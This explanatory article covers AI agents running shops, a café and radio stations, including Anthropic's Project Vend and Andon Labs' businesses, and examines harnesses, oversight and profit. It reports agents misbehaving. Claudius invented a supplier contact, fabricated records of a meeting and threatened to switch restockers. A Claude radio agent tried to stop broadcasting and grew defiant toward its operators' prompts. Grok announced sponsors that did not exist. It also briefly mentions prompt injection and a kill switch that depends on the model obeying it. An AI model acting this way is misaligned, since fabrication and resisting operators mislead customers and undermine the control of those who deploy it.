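# AI agents that run content and sales businesses with little human oversight

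## What does it mean for an AI agent to run a business?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using software tools. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the tools might be a web browser, an e-mail account or a shop's price list. Since 2025, companies and individuals have given agents a budget, accounts and the goal of making money, and let them run shops, radio stations, publications and online stores. The operator is the person or company that deploys the agent, supplies its money and accounts, and can stop it.

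One of the earliest such businesses was Project Vend, a shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic set it up in 2025 with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems for safety. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on roughly the first month, describes a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The shop lost money at first and did better in a second phase.

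Andon Labs later put an agent called Luna in charge of Andon Market, a shop with a lease and employees. An agent called Tally runs a smaller business, selling a $39 handbook on running agents through the website Running Unattended. Tally has $100, 60 days and a revenue target of $10,000, according to the site's *A business with nobody at the desk*.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. It cannot send an e-mail or change a price; it can only write out a request for another program to carry out. That program is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and decides when it runs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. In a shop the same cycle would go like this:

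1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. It contains the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and whatever has just happened, such as a customer's message.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for example a web search for a brand of soda.
3. If the model has asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
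4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces its next request. The cycle repeats until the model writes a reply that asks for no tool.

The basic design of an AI agent, one model calling tools in a standard loop, is not specific to commerce. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) recommends the same design to retailers, with tools that call the company's existing search, stock and pricing systems. The prompt and the tools make the agent a shopkeeper. In Project Vend, Anthropic told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Anthropic also gave it a starting balance, some limits on order size and an address at Andon Labs for requesting physical work.

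The model's only information about the current state of the business is the text in its prompt. For example, an employee claimed in a message to Claudius that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. A false message would have looked much the same. Outsiders exploit this, sometimes through prompt injection, where they put instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them.

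### The harness: memory, schedule, accounts and money

Each pass through the loop sends the model the whole conversation so far, so the prompt grows with every tool call. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. Bolin notes that an agent could use up this window by making hundreds of tool calls before it finishes a single reply. Codex handles this with compaction. Once the conversation passes a certain length, the harness replaces it with a much shorter version meant to preserve what matters.

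An agent running a shop has to keep track of details for months, and a shortened conversation history can easily lose one, such as who has already paid. Business harnesses therefore let the model write notes outside the conversation and read them later. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for noting the shop's balance and projected cash flow because the full history would have overwhelmed the context window. Tally's only memory between sessions is a set of plain text files. On its second day, the agent reported that the files totaled 218 lines and were wrong in two places. Such errors matter more than a slip in conversation because the agent starts its next session from the notes and may have nothing to check them against.

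Shazal and Koen advise most companies to use a database instead, where each remembered fact is a short record with a label, a value, a category and the session it came from. Ordinary software can search and check these records. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic moved in this direction by giving Claudius customer-management software for tracking orders, suppliers and deliveries, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

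The harness also has to restart the loop. A coding agent hands control back to the user when it finishes its task, but the work of running a shop never finishes, so an incoming message, a reminder or a schedule has to start the model again. Tally runs in scheduled sessions a few times a day. No model runs between sessions, so the agent cannot report that a session failed to start.

The accounts and money an agent has vary more than anything else from one business to the next. In the first phase of Project Vend, the e-mail tool could not send real e-mails, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling the model. Luna has far more, and Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, lists a bank account, procurement, e-mail, a phone system, the shop's website and social media, and the hiring and scheduling of staff. Tally has a prepaid card with $100 on it, and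 a person opened the accounts that an AI cannot legally open.

Some of these limits hold whatever the model does, while others depend on the model's compliance. Tally's card, for example, allows no more spending once the $100 is gone. Tally's harness also includes a file named STOP, meant as a kill switch, but according to the agent, in the cloud it works only if the model reads the file and obeys it.

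A harness also reflects guesses about what the model cannot do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these guesses become outdated as models improve. It gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit until engineers added resets to the harness. Business results therefore depend on both the model and the harness. Project Vend's second phase introduced newer models, new tools and new instructions over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

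### One order through the shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, and CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* together describe how an order moved through the shop. Suppose an employee wants a bag of imported candy.

An employee asks for an item in Slack, a workplace chat application, and the message is added to Claudius's prompt. In the first phase, the agent tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both before replying. Claudius therefore opens suppliers' websites in a browser, compares prices and delivery times, and works out a price that leaves a margin. Anthropic ranks this requirement among its most effective changes. Prices and wait times increased, but the quotes were more realistic.

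A second agent may then help decide what to offer the customer. Anthropic had added an AI "CEO", named Seymour Cash, to set targets and hold Claudius to them, and the two would negotiate over these offers. Seymour Cash was a weak check, approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

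Once there is a price, Claudius creates a payment link and sends it to the employee, so that the shop can collect the money before it orders anything. Claudius cannot buy the candy itself because Anthropic deliberately withheld any payment interface, so it submits a purchase request for a person to review. This step is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts.

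Claudius chose the supplier, set the price and dealt with the customer, while a person controlled the spending. When the candy arrived, someone else put it in the fridge or the container beside it, and the employee who ordered it got a message and came to pick it up.

### Degrees of oversight

An operator can put approval gates in front of everything, in front of a few actions, or nowhere.

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, works this way by default. This would be tedious for a shop, since even the candy order involves several web searches before there is anything to decide.

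Most operators will want to require approval only for some kinds of action. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a finance agent that reads files freely but needs a person's approval to delete a file or place a trade. Project Vend's check on purchases worked the same way. Tying approval to a particular tool avoids relying on the model to recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang expect to be hard to do reliably (*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, 2025). But it misses consequential actions taken through other tools. Claudius needed consent to spend money but not to make promises in Slack, and it was ready to agree to a fixed-price onion deal before an employee pointed out that US law bans deals of that kind.

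The operator can also review the agent's actions after it takes them. Luna's post describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules, none of which a person approved first. Someone who reads the records later can change the agent's instructions, but the supplier will already have received any order the agent placed.

Under the loosest oversight, people step in only when something breaks. Luna reports that when a checkout tool failed, it immediately turned to its overseers, whom it calls the Board. The number of interventions, meaning times a person corrects, rescues or overrules a running agent, is a good indication of how far a business runs by itself. Luna's post doesn't give that number. It replies to a commenter who asked for logs of human and AI decisions, but gives examples instead.

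Feng and colleagues offer a more formal scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from how capable the model is. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Their "operator" is a user who directs the work by hand, not the company that deploys the agent.) *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the scale alongside a rival one based on the agent's role, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it to sort companies' own agents by risk.

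On this scale, Project Vend and Andon Market come closest to the approver level, where the person deals only with what the agent cannot settle alone: failures, missing passwords, and sign-off on consequential actions. At the observer level, the user can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, which is stricter than most talk of "fully autonomous" businesses suggests. The approver level covers both a shop where a person checks every purchase and one where people only repair the till, so you can't tell from the label alone who controls the money.

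Requiring human approval does not guarantee careful review. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, where a bored user approves whatever comes up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits change with experience, using data only from Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, which seems plausible for busy supervisors of any kind of worker.

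(Correction: the sentence above should end at "watching and stepping in"; the words after that are a drafting slip.)

The same study looked at nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and almost half of the calls came from software engineering, so the figures are a poor guide to agents that run shops. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer, which an agent running a shop may do many times a day.

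### No human deciding, or no human working

People who describe a business as having "no human in the loop" usually mean that no person makes the routine decisions, though people may still work there. Luna's post names two employees, Felix and Kaia, and says that the agent cannot stock shelves or move furniture. Anthropic writes that the agents in Project Vend's second phase still needed "a great deal of human support" to deliver items, fill shelves, and get them out of awkward situations with customers.

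Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told executives that AI performs better when the operation is simpler (Fortune, 2026). Vending machines suit it well. A café or shop is harder because it involves contractors, baristas and city regulators. He also joked that "There's no API for a coffee maker", referring to the interface that lets one program control another.

### What counts as profit

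Human work costs money even when nobody sends a bill, and so does running the model. A fair test of whether an agent makes money has to count both:

profit = revenue − goods − fees − rent − model usage − (hours people put in × hourly wage)

The cost of goods is what the business pays its suppliers. Fees go to payment services and marketplaces. Rent covers premises or, for an online store, hosting. Model usage is what the operator pays for the text the model reads and writes. It can add up because each pass through the loop sends the accumulated history again. Harnesses reduce this cost by reusing earlier computation, and Shazal and Koen put the price of reused input at a tenth of the price of fresh input. They also advise companies to measure cost per completed task, since a cheap model that needs more attempts may not be cheaper overall. If the operator makes its own model, as Anthropic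 does, the fair figure for usage is what an outside customer would pay.

The hours include all time spent on stocking, deliveries, approvals and interventions, paid or unpaid, valued at the wage the operator would have to pay someone to do the work. Building the harness is a one-off cost, which a careful operator would spread over the life of the business.

Published accounts do not always follow this rule. Project Vend's first-phase instructions set an hourly fee for Andon Labs' physical labour but let the agent ask questions for free, so the shop paid nothing for the time spent answering them. Tally's log for its second day lists $0 spent, although the model had run several sessions by then and a person had set up the accounts, apparently because the ledger covers only the prepaid card.

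An invented example shows how much this can matter. A small shop has the following month:

| Item | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Goods | −$1,800 | $1,200 |
| Fees | −$100 | $1,100 |
| Rent | −$500 | $600 |
| Model usage | −$250 | $350 |
| People's hours (20 at $25) | −$500 | −$150 |

An operator who leaves out model usage and labour reports a profit of $600, but counting them turns that into a loss of $150. The 20 hours of labour a month come to only about 40 minutes a day, which is easy to overlook if the owner does the work in the evenings. At $25 an hour, the shop would break even with 14 hours of labour a month.

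## Have shops run by AI agents made money?

AI-run vending machines in offices now bring in more from sales than their goods cost, according to their operators. The two AI-run shops with rent and wages to pay, a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, were still losing money in the autumn of 2026. Andon Labs set up all of these businesses, and most of the figures come from Andon Labs, Anthropic or journalists who visited.

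### Project Vend's first month

Claudius first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and traded for about a month in the spring of 2025. Anthropic had told it that it could sell more than ordinary office snacks. One employee light-heartedly asked for a tungsten cube, and others then wanted cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid. Anthropic attributes the steepest drop in the shop's net worth to that purchase.

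The smaller mistakes were mostly about price too. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online in the United States for $15, and Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept charging for it after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when a citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

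Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although one employee estimated that they made up 99% of its customers. At that discount, a shop has to set list prices a third above cost to break even, and Claudius was already pricing some items below cost. When the employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

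The agent was better at buying. When asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it took up an employee's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order. Anthropic suspects that the agent had trouble with prices partly because its training as a helpful assistant left it too ready to give customers what they asked for, and partly because the software around it lacked proper business tools.

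Claudius also made errors that had little to do with trade. On the afternoon of March 31, 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where no Sarah worked. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that it had no body, it tried to send several e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after noticing that the date was April 1. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which someone explained the whole thing as an April Fool's joke.

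Anthropic does not know what triggered this. An ordinary supplier might well have dropped a customer who behaved this way, but Andon Labs was running the experiment and kept restocking the fridge.

The shop lost money in its first month even though it paid no rent for its space in Anthropic's office. Counting the full cost of model usage and people's work would make the loss bigger. It is harder to say how an agent like this would have done selling to strangers. Anthropic's employees tolerated mistakes and wanted novelties that few offices would order, which helped sales, but they also pressed the agent for discounts from the start, which hurt its margins.

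### Project Vend's second phase

The shop stayed open, and Claudius then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. The shop added a second machine in San Francisco, then one in New York and one in London. According to Anthropic, by December 2025 the locations combined rarely had a week with a negative profit margin.

Part of the improvement came from a second agent, Clothius, which took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks. Many of its products made a decent profit, and the most popular custom item was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Clothius even made money on some of the tungsten cubes. That became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave the cubes itself, which raised the margin on each one. But the cubes are truly profitable only once their sales have covered the cost of the machine, which Anthropic doesn't give.

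Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from that of Claudius, which could focus on food and drink. It suspects that the "CEO" agent, whose job was not clearly separate, may have held the business back. Anthropic ranks the mandatory check on prices and delivery times among its most effective changes, and compares it to the checklists companies use to keep employees from repeating old mistakes.

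Because so many changes overlapped, that ranking is a judgement by people who watched the shop. Some of the improvement in margins may also have come from the buyers, as Anthropic admits it helped that its employees had begun to tire of pushing Claudius for deals. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where customers were less tired of haggling, that went bankrupt after reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock.

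The sums involved were small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales at just over $14,000 for seven vending machines, or about $2,000 each, and adds that these are sales and not profits. A message from the "CEO" agent, which Anthropic published, gives the shop's revenue for the third quarter so far as $2,649.20, against a target of $15,000. (The message also gets the remaining gap wrong by about $64.)

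At this scale, the cost of human labour determines whether the shop makes a profit. If the shop had met its $15,000 target for the quarter at a 50% margin, the minimum under the "CEO" agent's pricing rule, it would have had $7,500 left after paying for the goods, or about $577 a week. At $25 an hour, that would pay for 23 hours of work a week across all the machines, with nothing left for model usage. People at Andon Labs and in Anthropic's offices stocked shelves, delivered orders, reviewed purchases and sorted out disputes. Anthropic does not publish their hours or say that it deducted the cost of their work.

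"Profitable" here probably means that the goods sold for more than they cost. In a September 2026 post, Andon Labs claims that by the end of 2025 the best models could run a vending machine at a profit (summarised in Japanese in technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*). Anthropic was more guarded in December 2025, joking that a cynic might question expanding a business abroad when it could not yet reliably make money on its most popular items.

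### Andon Market

For its next shop, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It put $100,000 in a bank account and gave its agent Luna a debit card and the task of turning a profit. Andon Market opened on April 10, 2026, with Luna running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

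Luna did much of the work of setting up the shop. It found painters and contractors on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. The founders of Andon Labs, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, were still involved in the spending. Petersson told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000, but the company continued to approve significant purchases.

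The agent chose the stock after researching the neighbourhood. Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara* reports that it settled on a theme of "slow living", with books, candles and board games, and told NBC News that the contrast with an AI owner was intentional. Visitors found artisan snacks and books including *Brave New World* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI. Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market* also mentions tungsten cubes.

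A gift shop suits a wealthy shopping street, but Luna misjudged what to stock and how much. The Times reporter found two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms, and candles in many shapes, sizes and scents, which Luna kept reordering. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Some of the T-shirts, hoodies and mugs meant to carry its smiley-face logo came back from the printer with only a circle.

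Luna's staffing mistakes directly cost the shop sales. According to Forbes BiH, Petersson described a day when nobody came to work because Luna had got the shifts wrong, and it wrote to employees in a panic. Luna also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend. Less than two weeks after the opening, the Times found that scheduling mistakes had closed the shop for three days in a row, roughly a quarter of the days since it opened. Luna also tried to hire a worker in Afghanistan for a job in San Francisco, which Forbes BiH takes as a sign of the agent's difficulty with online interfaces and geography.

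One obstacle to sales came from the founders, who left out price tags so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna, the agent, what things cost. In September a reporter for SFGate, whose account Slashdot quotes, tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soda. The clerk standing there could not take the money, and Luna, on the phone, apparently misheard the name and replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

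### The boutique's accounts

The first reports conflict. The Times reported that the shop had lost $13,000 since opening. On April 22, within days of that article, Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quoted a claim that Luna was making a profit. That may have meant only that items were selling for more than they cost. The $13,000 can hardly be a trading loss alone, because rent and one clerk's wages for that period come to only about $4,000. Much of the rest probably went on stock and fitting out, which any new shop has to pay for.

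KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months in, the SFGate reporter saw on the shop's monitors that about $60,000 of the $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of running the shop's AI model. The reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon. Around the same time, a clerk an hour into his shift told IEEE Spectrum that two people had come in and that both had taken free pins and stickers without buying anything.

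The fall of $40,000 makes the loss look smaller than it was. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week. Luna paid one employee $24 an hour and the other two $22, so keeping a single person in the shop at the lower rate costs $1,232 a week. Applying the profit formula to the 22 weeks from the opening to mid-September gives this:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue minus model usage | below $0 |
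| Rent (5 months at $7,500) | −$37,500 |
| One clerk (22 weeks at $1,232) | about −$27,000 |
| Goods and fees | unknown |
| Result | a loss of more than $64,500 |

This is a minimum because it leaves out all the stock, the painters, any shift with two people, and the time Andon Labs staff spend approving purchases and repairing the system. But it assumes that the shop kept its posted hours, which it sometimes did not.

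Luna's account fell by only about $40,000. Paying all these bills from it would have reduced it by at least $64,500, so Andon Labs must be covering some of them with other money. Those may include wages, because Fortune reports that the employees formally work for Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The account's balance therefore doesn't show the full cost of the experiment.

The shop was still trading in mid-September 2026, with about two and a half years left on its lease. A month earlier, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The shop's survival is little evidence of its prospects as a business, because Petersson and Backlund want to find out where the agent fails, and an owner who lived off the takings might have closed by then. *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar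 Store* (Observer, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying "that is fine" of the parts that don't work, because they show how far off full automation is.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm's Vasastan district on April 18, 2026, eight days after opening the boutique. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. Mona's short instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, according to an Associated Press story cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026).

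Mona handled the opening well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and set up accounts with bakery wholesalers. It was much worse at day-to-day buying. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a staff of a few people.

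Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames the limited context window, which makes Mona lose track of old orders. That would explain the gloves and the napkins, and an inventory system like the one Claudius had already received should help. But Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode, according to the Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. When fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones. A perfect record of past orders would not have prevented either purchase, because Mona did not understand what the kitchen could do or what goes into a sandwich.

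The baristas put the odd purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame". These orders attracted most of the attention. By about May 12 the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to the Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The story attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs. That seems far more likely than Landymore's explanation, needless supplies, since even at ten cents apiece 3,000 gloves cost only $300.

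The more serious problem was that sales later fell. In its first week the café served about 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, and the $5,700 works out to roughly $240 a day. By November it was recording fewer than ten purchases on most days, according to Tuutti's (2026) *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. One purchase can cover several customers, but the drop is too large for that to explain it.

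Tuutti adds that on many days the café spent at least as much on model usage as it took in. That left nothing for coffee beans, rent or a barista, so the café lost money on those days. The other days were probably not much better. Ten purchases at a generous $10 each would bring in $100, enough to pay one barista for four hours at $25 an hour.

Curiosity may explain the early crowd. Reporters from several countries came in the first weeks, and people visited because an AI was in charge. These customers have little reason to return unless the coffee is good and the sandwiches are on the menu. The outdoor tables will also have brought in less money in November in Sweden. Sales figures alone are not enough to separate these effects from those of Mona's management.

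### How much of the loss was the agent's doing?

Andon Labs set some of the largest costs before either agent had sold anything. It chose the premises in both cities and the telephone checkout in San Francisco. A human manager with the same lease and checkout might also have lost money, as many new shops do in their first year. Testing this would require giving a person a matching shop on the same terms, but Andon Labs opened one boutique and one café, each run by an agent. Comparing the two can't show whether a human would have done better, because they differ in AI model, city, trade and budget.

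The models also changed during this time. In the September post that technews summarises, Andon Labs acknowledges that both businesses lose money and mentions high rent and staff costs. It also describes a clear qualitative improvement in how the agents work each time the underlying model gets better, and expects both businesses to become profitable eventually. In Stockholm, daily sales appear to have fallen over roughly the same months, so any improvement in the agent's decisions had not yet brought in more customers.

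Andon Labs has an interest in how these stories come out. Its September post announced that it was opening Pion, the system behind its AI-run businesses, to other companies. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the boutique except as marketing for the startup. But Andon Labs shows customers its takings on a screen in both places, which a company that only wanted to advertise would be unlikely to do. Outsiders can check the sales, but they can't tell whether there is a profit because the screen leaves out the rent, the bill for the model and the hours of Andon's own staff.

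In April, Luna calculated that the boutique would break even at about $500 a day, according to bzh.life. If that figure meant sales, it was too low. Rent and a single clerk come to about $12,800 a month, and sales of $500 a day would bring in about $15,200, leaving 16 cents of every dollar for the goods, the fees and the model. If the shop bought its stock at half the retail price, it would need sales of nearly $850 a day before paying for the model. That is about thirty of its $28 mugs a day, or nearly four for each hour it is open.

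## Can an AI agent run a radio station or a publication?

AI agents have kept internet radio stations on the air for months, but two of the four best-documented stations spent 84 days in a row repeating themselves. All four belong to Andon FM, a project that Andon Labs started in December 2025. The stations have no lease and no shop staff, so they avoid the largest costs of the boutique and the café. Their product depends more directly on the quality of the model's writing than a shop's does, because listeners hear the text itself, while a shop uses it to place orders and set prices.

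### Four stations with $20 each

Anthropic's Claude runs Thinking Frequencies, OpenAI's GPT runs OpenAIR, Google's Gemini runs Backlink Broadcast, and xAI's Grok runs Grok and Roll Radio. According to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), each agent started with $20, enough for a few songs, and had to earn the rest. All four received the same instructions to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* quotes another line from the instructions, "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

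The agents controlled nearly everything a small station does. Shimabukuro (2026), an article on autonomous radio written with ChatGPT's assistance, lists their tasks as buying songs, building a schedule, keeping the broadcast queue full around the clock, searching the web for news, replying to people on X, handling the money and reading the audience statistics. The agents also wrote everything the presenter said, and other software turned that text into speech and put it in the stream.

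Bug's *Može li umjetna inteligencija samostalno voditi radio stanicu?* noted in May 2026 that Andon FM's website labelled each station "No human in the loop". The label was accurate for the songs and the words, but people at Andon Labs replaced the models, rebuilt the harness and at one point took Grok's station off the air because it had become so bad.

Almost nobody listened to the stations until Andon Labs publicised them in May, so the agents had very little feedback for their first five months. Most of what is known about the agents' decline comes from this period.

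### How the broadcasts got worse

According to Andon Labs, Gemini began as the best presenter of the four, with a warm, natural style. After about 96 hours it started pairing disasters with pop songs. In one broadcast it gave the wind speed, storm surge and estimated 500,000 deaths of the 1970 Bhola cyclone in what is now Bangladesh, then introduced "Timber" by Pitbull and Kesha. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* quotes the agent's explanation that the song is about falling trees and its lyrics include "it's going down". Presenters also link items by theme, but the agent did not take into account how this link would sound.

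Bug reports that Gemini first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on January 6. Four days later it was using the phrase 80 times a day, and by the end of the month 229 times, or about once every six minutes. The phrase went on to appear in roughly 99% of the station's commentary for 84 days. Every segment also followed the same template, with eight programme names that rotated by time of day. Andon Labs called the result "unbearable to listen to". Gemini also called its listeners "biological processors", and when it failed to buy songs it blamed a "digital blockade" by corporations, according to Watson's *«Unerträglich»*. Gizmodo attributes the small music selection to a lack of funds.

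Grok had trouble keeping its working notes out of its broadcasts. Its speech included mathematical typesetting code, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". It repeated the same weather report about every three minutes for 84 days. Antena 3's *Patru modele AI și-au făcut propriile posturi de radio* describes another broadcast in which Grok kept repeating "Fresh air time, let's pivot hard" and then went silent.

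In May, Andon Labs moved the station to a newer model, Grok 4.3, and the problem reversed. Of the 5,404 messages the agent produced in one week, only about 3% contained anything for listeners to hear, or roughly one message an hour. The rest were web searches, attempts to buy songs, checks on the account balance and similar tasks. Andon Labs thought the spoken messages sounded more human than anything the station had broadcast before.

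Claude's station turned into a protest channel. On January 8, Claude searched the news and found reports that an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. It named her on air, condemned the White House, urged federal agents to choose the right side and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. According to Bug, its use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 times a day to 6,383. That averages more than four times a minute, so the count probably includes text that never went on air.

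The agent also talked about unions, strikes and work-life balance, and began to apply these ideas to itself. In a long broadcast on March 4, it told listeners that the system was "designed to keep me performing" and directed them to immigration justice organisations. It tried to stop broadcasting altogether. Andon Labs had set up automated messages of encouragement to keep the station going, but the agent treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant.

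GPT was the exception. It wrote slow prose that Andon Labs compared to short stories, and it introduced songs by naming their producers and release years. It mentioned real political figures or institutions 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. It covered the Minneapolis shooting in several broadcasts, but Gizmodo reports that it left out the details and never named the victim.

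Andon Labs also measured each station's vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words (the type-token ratio). GPT scored 35%, well ahead of the others. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring, so a station that talks less will score higher even if its style is no more varied. The comparison is fair only between samples of the same length. Still, it is easy to believe that GPT's vocabulary was much more varied than that of a station that repeated one weather report for 84 days.

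### Why a station gets stuck

The agent loop may explain the repetition. Each time the model introduces a song, its prompt already contains its earlier introductions. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompt, so a phrase that has appeared a few times becomes more likely to appear again, and each use adds another example to copy.

Suppose a catchphrase appears in 30% of recent segments, and this leads the model to use it in 40% of new ones. Once those new segments fill the history, the model will use the phrase even more often, until it appears in nearly every segment. If the model used it in only 20% of new segments, the phrase would die out. A small difference between models could therefore determine whether a station stays varied or becomes repetitive.

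Gemini's catchphrase followed this pattern closely. After it first appeared, its use rose to 80 times a day, then 229, then almost every segment. The instructions probably encouraged the repetition, since an agent told to develop a radio personality has a reason to treat a recurring phrase as part of its style. The agents also had little new material to write about, which made repetition more likely. They had few songs, almost no listeners and 24 hours a day to fill.

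Imitation explains less about which topic a station fixates on. Claude found its theme through a news search, and Andon Labs thinks its fixation on that event was "probably arbitrary", because a different week's news would have given it another cause to take up. Grok's leaked code and stray words also look like a separate fault, in which the agent broadcast text meant for itself.

GPT is the hardest case for the theory to explain. If it was reading its own past broadcasts like the others, it could have fallen into the same loop, yet it developed no repeated phrases. Either GPT copies itself less strongly, or it was copying better early broadcasts. In the second case, its steady, restrained style would also be a harmless result of imitation.

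Replacing the models partly tested whether the old broadcasts alone kept a station stuck. If they did, a new model reading them should have carried on in the same way, but Grok 4.3 did not continue the weather reports. Claude's station had been running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Andon Labs reports that it became more stable after switching to Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Both cases suggest that the choice of model matters. But Grok's near-silence could also be a loop, because a history full of messages with no speech is also a pattern that a model can continue.

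Andon Labs also moved the stations to a different harness in the same period. If that cleared the history or changed how much of it went into the prompt, it could have ended the repetition without a new model. Gemini's catchphrase and Grok's weather report also both lasted exactly 84 days. Two unrelated models are unlikely to have stopped repeating themselves after the same number of days, so either Andon Labs changed something for both stations or it counted both over the same period. A proper test would run two copies of the same model in the same harness and remove the old broadcasts from one copy's prompt.

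### What the stations earned

In their first five months, the four stations together made a few hundred dollars and spent all of it on music. Gemini closed the only sponsorship deal, in which a startup paid $45 for a month of advertising. Several other deals fell through. Grok announced nonexistent sponsors from xAI and the cryptocurrency business. Some of the income came from listeners. Journalists heard Gemini thank someone for a $3 donation and promise to spend it on more songs.

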